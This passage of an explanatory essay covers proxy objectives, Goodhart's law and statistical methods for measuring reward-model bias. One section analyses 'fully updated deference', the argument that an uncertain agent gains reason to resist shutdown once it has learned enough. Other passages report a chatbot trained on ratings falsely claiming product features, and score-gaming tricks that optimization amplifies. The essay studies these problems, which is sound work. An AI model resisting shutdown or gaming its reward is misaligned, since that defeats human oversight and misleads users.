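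| What the agent maximizes | Each known feature | Each cheap uncertain feature | Each expensive uncertain feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known features | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 features people care about | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of those 105 features | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first row is an example of Goodhart's law, because the agent ignores 100 things that people care about. In the second row, the agent somewhat raises the features that take few resources to raise, but it almost ignores those that take many, although about four of them probably matter. In the third row, it raises all the features that take many resources, because there is a 99% chance that people care about at least one of them. This is right if a single missing feature can ruin everything else.

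Armstrong admits that he gave the agent a complete list of features, and that a real agent might not know whether people want more or less of something. He later wrote in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the list leaves out a key feature. It is also a problem if the agent treats a necessity as something it can trade away. Getting the number of important features wrong does much less harm.

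Abram Demski is more doubtful in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He points out that an average of flawed objectives is also flawed, and asks why optimizing the average should be safe when optimizing its components is not. The average may be closer to the true objective, but a strong enough search could still find plans that exploit its remaining flaws.

Suppose there are four equally likely candidates for the true objective. A cautious plan scores 5 under each of them, while an extreme plan scores 10 under three and −8 under the fourth. The agent chooses the extreme plan because its average is higher, at 5.5. If the fourth candidate is the true objective, the result is terrible, even though the agent considered that candidate and gave it a fair weight. As Demski explains, a candidate's weight determines the rate at which the agent trades it against the others. The weight doesn't guarantee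 that the chosen plan will score well under that candidate.

Demski's other objections concern the probabilities themselves. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require *realizability*, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. Without it, a posterior may settle on the closest false hypothesis, as in the earlier examples, or keep swinging between hypotheses as evidence comes in. Bayesian updating also doesn't guarantee calibration. An agent could repeatedly see its chosen plans turn out worse than it predicted and still not fully correct its estimates. Demski thinks that a method designed for calibration would handle these repeated errors better, though it would help less with extreme plans that the agent has rarely tried. It would also need a record of how good the plans really were, which biased labels would not provide.

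In his reply to Demski, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. He wants to ensure it by defining the objective as the output of a specified process for working out people's preferences, so that the correct answer is in the set by construction. The approach then depends on the normative assumptions behind the process.

He also argues that the true objective probably involves steep losses when something essential is missing. If the extreme plan scored −100 under the fourth candidate instead of −8, its average would be −17.5, and the agent would choose the cautious plan. So a candidate with modest weight can still prevent a disaster, but only if the agent knows how bad the disaster would be under that candidate. Demski accepts that such extra assumptions help but leaves open which ones would be enough.

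Another participant in the discussion suggested that an uncertain agent would ask people before trying anything that one of its candidate objectives scored very badly. Demski replied that asking uses resources and that eventually the answers would no longer distinguish between the remaining candidates. The agent would then optimize their average. Because the candidates all fit the same feedback, they would mostly give similar scores to familiar plans, but their scores for strange plans would vary more. A powerful search might therefore look for strange plans that most of them score extremely highly.

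A more cautious rule, such as taking the worst case over the candidates, might avoid this. But Armstrong points out that a worst-case rule can be absurdly cautious. It would treat all of a trillion trillion features as essential even if only one was. He argues that any good reason for caution can be included in the average, as the steep losses were. That holds only for dangers the designers have thought of, and he concedes that a worst-case rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences.

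### Is there a true objective to be uncertain about?

Demski also doubts that people have a true utility function, a single consistent scale on which every outcome has a value. If they don't, no hypothesis about that function can be correct, and it is unclear what the agent's probabilities refer to. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives everyday reasons for the same doubt. People want something but not its consequences, or want it under one name and reject it under another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which question order changed how people assessed their own values.

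Distinguishing the proxy from the objective requires much less than a utility function. The objective can mean only what labelers would endorse with better information. In the example of the flat wrong answer, 700 of 1,000 raters chose it. If 900 of the 1,000 would choose the hedged answer after seeing a reliable fact-check, whatever order they saw the evidence in, then the original labels are biased toward the flat answer relative to the objective.

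Other comparisons may have no stable answer. For example, 60% of well-informed raters might prefer a frank letter of condolence to a soothing one if they think about honesty first, but only 40% if they think about comfort first. There would then be no fact about which letter is better, and a system could at most learn the range of answers that different kinds of reflection would produce. A narrow interval around 60% would be misleading even if it correctly predicted what raters say when asked about honesty first.

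"Better information" also needs a definition. Someone has to decide which facts the raters see, who presents them and how long the raters have to think. More argument does not always help, because the language models learned to build consistent cases for false conclusions. Choosing a procedure requires another normative assumption, and different choices could produce different objectives. But in cases like the flat wrong answer, nearly any sensible procedure would lead to the same verdict, so the gap between label and objective is real there.

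### When there is nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the objective seemed to offer one more protection. If an agent believes that people know something about its objective that it doesn't, it has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off, because an attempt to switch it off would be evidence that its current plan is wrong. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, has developed this idea.

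Alexander explains the problem of *fully updated deference*, an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization. Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely. A plan made for the right objective is worth 10, and a plan made for a wrong one is worth nothing. If people switch the agent off and carry on without it, they achieve 6 whichever objective is right.

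| Option | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Act now on a guess | 3.3 |
| Let people switch it off | 6 |
| Resist, learn which objective is right, then act | 10, minus the cost of learning |

If the agent could only guess or give in, it would let people switch it off. But if learning lowers its utility by less than 4, learning is the better option. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to defer to them. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain. Uncertainty it can't resolve doesn't change this, because it can act on the average of the remaining candidate objectives.

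This would be fine if the right objective were among the three, but if it isn't, the agent's 10 points may be worth nothing to people. Alexander imagines an agent that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color, so it has a good reason to ask. Once people answer "red", it stops deferring and makes red paperclips.

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replies that this problem comes from a bad prior. In MIRI's version of the example, the agent gives the true human objective a probability of zero, and he thinks any supporter of the approach would insist on a positive one. If the true objective is among the candidates and the agent is right that a shutdown would be worse for it, people lose nothing when the agent refuses. If the agent is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake about the world, and a more capable agent should make fewer of those.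 Vendrov adds that building an agent with such a broad prior may be too hard or too costly, and that he is not arguing for the approach as a whole.

His reply works only if the agent also draws the right conclusions from people's behavior. An agent could give the true objective a positive probability and still rule it out later because its model of the labeler was wrong, as the robot did with the distant prize. More intelligence would not correct this, because the agent would have correctly followed its own rules for interpreting evidence.

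Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human comparisons, replied that uncertainty does not keep an agent open to correction after it has updated on all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right objective with unlimited data. He said that many researchers think this is very hard to find, and want agents that accept correction so that they don't have to find it. For them, fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't remove the need for such a procedure. Vendrov largely agreed, and said any remaining disagreement was about how best to explain the difficulty.

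Alexander reports an exchange in which Russell and Yudkowsky reached a similar point. Russell objected that specifying a rule for learning preferences is progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule is probably much simpler to state than everything people want. But he answered that if the rule learns the wrong objective, the agent will pursue that objective and resist shutdown just as if someone had programmed it in directly.

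The uncertainty may still be useful while it lasts. Christiano thinks the approach could plausibly serve as a stopgap, and describes Russell's hope that cognitive science can keep improving the models of people as AI systems become more capable. Each generation of systems would then need only a labeler model good enough for the decisions that generation makes, even if none of these models would lead to the right objective with unlimited data.

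## What outside evidence can measure the gap?

A stopgap of this kind works only while each labeler model is good enough for the decisions at hand. Labels alone can't show whether it is, because many combinations of true value and bias fit them equally well. Checking this requires a *reference measurement*, a measurement of the true objective whose errors are independent of those in the labels.

To measure the gap, it matters more that a second rater's errors are independent of the errors in the original labels than that they are small. Suppose the original labels take 2 points off every hedged answer. If a hurried fact-checker makes random errors of about 2 points per answer, the error in her average over 400 answers is only about 0.1. A careful rater who penalizes hedging as the original labels do would agree closely with them, so comparing the two would show no gap.

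### Candidates for a reference

How confident an answer sounds doesn't affect whether it matches an answer key or passes software tests, but these checks may cover only part of what people want. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as successful if it passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

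The maintainers are an example of better-informed raters. Extra time and knowledge remove some mistakes, but specialists may dislike hedging as much as anyone else. Asking them to check each factual claim separately, without seeing the answer's wording, would make their errors more independent of the labels.

Later outcomes can reveal what raters didn't know when they gave their ratings. *RLHS* tested a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A shopper's utility was −1 for a purchase that lacked a required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When shoppers instead learned how their purchase had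 turned out before rating the chatbot, training raised utility above zero.

A language model simulated those outcomes and could be wrong. But its errors did not depend on what the chatbot had told the shopper, so the chatbot could not get a better rating by raising false hopes. Real outcomes have the same advantage, although they arrive late and depend partly on luck.

A second AI judge is the cheapest source of outside evidence, but usually the least independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with classifier-like ones that output only probabilities. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with human labels. More capable models from the same vendors made the same errors.

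### Correcting an average

Reference measurements are usually too expensive to collect for every item. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few of them with many proxy scores:

corrected average = average proxy score on all N items + average of (reference − proxy) on n checked items

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Its 95% margin of error is

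1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference between reference and proxy, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the proxy scores.

Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 answers as acceptable (1) or not (0) and accepts 80% of them. The proxy average is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the proxy alone gives a margin of 0.008. Fact-checkers then examine 200 answers chosen at random. They reject 29 that the reward model accepted and accept 5 that it rejected, so the mean difference is −24/200, or −0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The corrected average is 0.68, with a margin of about 0.06. The true share of acceptable answers is probably between 62% and 74%, well below the proxy's interval of 79% to 81%.

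Nearly all of that margin comes from the 200 checks, so scoring another million answers with the reward model would barely change it. Halving the margin would take a little over 800 checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples and warns that researchers who treat predictions as reference labels will collect too few real ones.

The margin depends on how much the proxy's error varies between items, not on its average size. If a proxy overrated every answer by exactly 0.12, a single check would reveal the whole bias. A poor proxy only widens the interval, provided the checked items are a random sample of all the items and the proxy did not train on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the proxy did train on the checked items, its errors on them will be unusually small and the interval will be too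 narrow.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a similar correction on answers from several language models to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Confidence intervals calculated from a cheap judge's raw scores never contained the average score from the reference judge, GPT-5, in 50 repetitions, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Because the reference was a language model, the experiment shows that the statistical method works but not that GPT-5's scores match what people want.

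### Reusing a correction

A correction fitted to one system may not hold for another. Landesberg and Narayan fitted theirs to one language model's answers and tried it on four other systems. It worked for three, but the fourth had instructions to write unhelpful, confusing answers, and the correction overestimated their average quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 answers from each new system before reusing a correction.

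Comparisons between systems are especially easy to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows what Fiedler would have concluded from the verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
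|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate checks for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse. It divides the difference between the two models' acceptance rates by the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. With a gap of 0.38, a difference of 12.7 points becomes 33 points. The correction assumes that the gap is the same for both models, but it was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Separate checks, analyzed with PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, got the direction right, but the interval narrowly missed the true value because a judge this poor adds little information.

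### Averages and individual answers

In the example with 200 checks, the reward model probably accepted about 1,450 unacceptable answers out of 10,000, but the developers have identified only 29 of them. Subtracting 0.12 from every score would correct the average but leave the ranking unchanged, so a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would still pick the same one.

The average difference can be zero when the ranking is badly wrong. If a proxy underrates hedged answers by 0.2 and overrates equally many unhedged ones by 0.2, the errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan note that their test can't rule out such errors within subgroups.

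A judge's overall agreement with a reference can mislead for the same reason. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing an answer. The judge achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this figure from 21% to 61%.

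Developers can correct individual scores by estimating how the error depends on an answer's features. When Landesberg and Narayan let their correction depend on length as well as the judge's score, it ranked 94.4% of pairs of systems correctly, up from 91.8%. Such a correction covers only the features that developers thought to include, and each added feature leaves fewer checks for each group. With 100 checks each for hedged and unhedged answers, the margin for each group's correction would be about 0.08.

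### Checking what optimization selects

A random sample of ordinary answers can miss the errors that matter most after optimization. Suppose 1 answer in 100 uses a trick that always earns the highest score. A sample of 200 ordinary answers would contain about two of these, which would hardly change the average. But if a system writes 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, 63% of the answers it keeps will use the trick, or about 127 in a sample of 200. Developers therefore have to check the optimized system's own outputs, and repeat the checks as training changes those outputs.

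The sample also has to include confident verdicts. In the earlier example, a reward model got 300 of 1,000 uncertain pairs wrong and 900 of 9,000 confident ones. A developer who checks 100 pairs from each group should find error rates of about 30% and 10%. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

with a margin of about 5.4 percentage points. Checks on the uncertain pairs alone would provide no estimate for the other nine tenths.

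Checking only uncertain pairs would correct the most mistakes. But to measure the overall error rate most precisely, about 171 of the 200 checks should go to confident pairs, because there are so many of them. That would reduce the margin of error to about 4.4 points.

### References that make mistakes

Few references are perfect, but random errors in them do little harm to a corrected average because they cancel over many items. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026), a study of which records experts should label, notes that its results still hold under such noise, but with a larger variance.

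Noise does more damage when developers want to know how much error a panel of reward models shares. If the reference underrates an answer by 1 point, every model in the panel will appear to overrate it by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a reference looks exactly like shared error. Write e for the error of the panel's average score and η for the error of the reference. The measured error is e − η, and its variance is

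Var(e) + Var(η)

Squaring prevents positive and negative errors from canceling, so the second term remains no matter how many answers the developers check. η shifts every model's measured error equally, so the panel's disagreement doesn't change.

Two references can remove the extra term. The developers measure the panel's error against each reference, multiply the two results for each answer, and average the products. If all the errors average zero and are independent of one another, then

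average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = Var(e)

Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the panel's true error variance was 0.625 and each reference had a noise variance of 1. They estimated the panel's error variance as 1.626 with one reference and 0.623 with two.

The method fails if the references share the panel's bias. Suppose both references and all the reward models mark down hedged answers by the same amount. The penalty cancels out when the developers subtract a reference's score from the panel's, so a badly biased panel would look accurate.

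Afrin and Shihab also compared two real reward models that might serve as references, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. On GSM8K, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42. When at least one answer was correct, the two models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. If both models had measured quality with independent noise, their scores would have been positively correlated, so at least one was unsuitable for open-ended prompts, but the scores aren't enough to tell which. Programming tests didn't help either, because the small language model in that experiment failed all of them.

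### Why a guarantee needs so many checks

Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee for best-of-K selection. It limits how much the panel can overrate the chosen answer, apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt. For each of m prompts, the developers draw two answers and measure the difference in the panel's error between them, using both references. This gives an estimate of the error variance, to which the guarantee adds a safety allowance of

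4 × √(log(1/δ)/(2m))

when all scores lie between 0 and 1. Here δ is the accepted chance that the resulting limit is too low.

A test on GSM8K used 80 pairs of answers and δ = 0.025, with the answer key as one reference. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, selection method and K, the guaranteed limit on the error was simply the largest value the scale allowed.

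The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so reducing it from 0.61 to 0.017 would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000. Estimating an average to within 0.06 took only 200 checks, but the guarantee needs many more pairs because it assumes almost nothing about the distribution of errors and must hold for the answer a search picks out.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

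The earlier exchange rate suggests how to divide a budget between cheap, biased labels and expensive, unbiased ones. If unlimited biased labels are worth only s²/b² unbiased ones, buying biased labels is attractive at first, but adding more eventually stops helping. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found this pattern when they trained Llama 3 8B to answer commonsense questions, first on labels from a much smaller language model and then on correct labels. They assumed that the smaller model's labels cost 10 cents each and correct labels cost $1.

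| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

These models are old, and the thresholds have probably changed. Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about ten. The errors in the cheap labels also came from a weak model, and a stronger model can partly overcome them using its existing knowledge. A habit that raters share, such as penalizing hedges, may be easier for a model to learn and harder to overcome than those errors.

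The table shows how to train the most accurate model, but Mallen and Belrose could measure accuracy only because they had a separate test set with correct labels. Developers who use every good label for training have none left to measure the gap.

A large set of cheap proxy scores can save relatively few checks. In the example with 10,000 answers, adding the proxy scores to the 200 checks reduced the margin from 0.065 to 0.056, about as much as 67 more checks would have. If a check costs less than about 150 times as much as a proxy score, the developer would do better to buy more checks. PPI++, which gives a poor proxy less weight, would lower that threshold to about 100 times. Afrin and Shihab cite a more general limit that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, a few reference labels can't in general make the savings arbitrarily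 large.

Developers with a panel of judges can use their reference labels either to pick the best judges or to correct every judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that correcting the whole panel usually works better than dropping its least accurate members.

### Auditing the conditions of labeling

The conditions in which people label provide some evidence about bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and distressing material may change what raters prefer, for example by making them favor answers that offer immediate comfort. They work out what such an effect would do but have not measured one.

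Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The share of labels favoring that answer rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. If the share would otherwise have been 50%, the fitted score gap shifts by 0.12, and training can enlarge the effect. Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

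An audit would need records that published datasets usually lack, such as who gave each label, how long that rater had been working, what they had recently seen and when the instructions changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session or shift for many raters at once after an operational change. Preferences that stayed stable after accounting for topic, instructions and the model being rated would count against their hypothesis.

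Such an audit can reveal a bias without any reference. Suppose developers assign pairs at random, and raters choose the flat answer 55% of the time early in a shift and 70% late in it. Because the pairs are equivalent on average, at least one of these figures must be 7.5 points or more from the correct share. The audit can't show which one, and it would miss a dislike of hedging that stays the same all day, but it can show where reference checks would be most useful. Developers could randomly vary time limits or instructions in the same way.

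### When nobody can measure the objective

When a task has no answer key, experts disagree and outcomes would take decades to appear, developers can test the same raters on similar tasks with known answers. Mallen and Belrose describe a version called *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a capable model on questions that experts can check. Raters who punish hedging in mathematics may well do so in policy advice too, but nobody can directly check whether the bias measured in one applies to the other.

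Pairs of answers that differ only in a feature that should not matter can reveal rater bias even when nobody knows whether the answers are true. If both answers have the same content and the same justified level of confidence, a preference for one is a bias. Partial checks can also set an upper limit on accuracy. If 15% of reports cite sources that don't exist, at most 85% are fully accurate, whatever the raters thought of them.

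Developers can also calculate how much bias it would take to reverse a conclusion. Suppose raters approve of 80% of one system's answers and 74% of another's. The ranking holds only if bias favors the first system by less than 6 points. Now suppose the first system hedges much less, and the same raters' preference for unhedged answers moved approval by 20 points on questions with known answers. Then the comparison doesn't establish which system is better.

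Some judgments, such as whether a text is toxic, have no single correct answer. For these, *Optimal Expert Annotation* notes that its method estimates the average according to the annotators' own judgments. Developers can report such a figure as the share of answers that a particular group approved under stated conditions.
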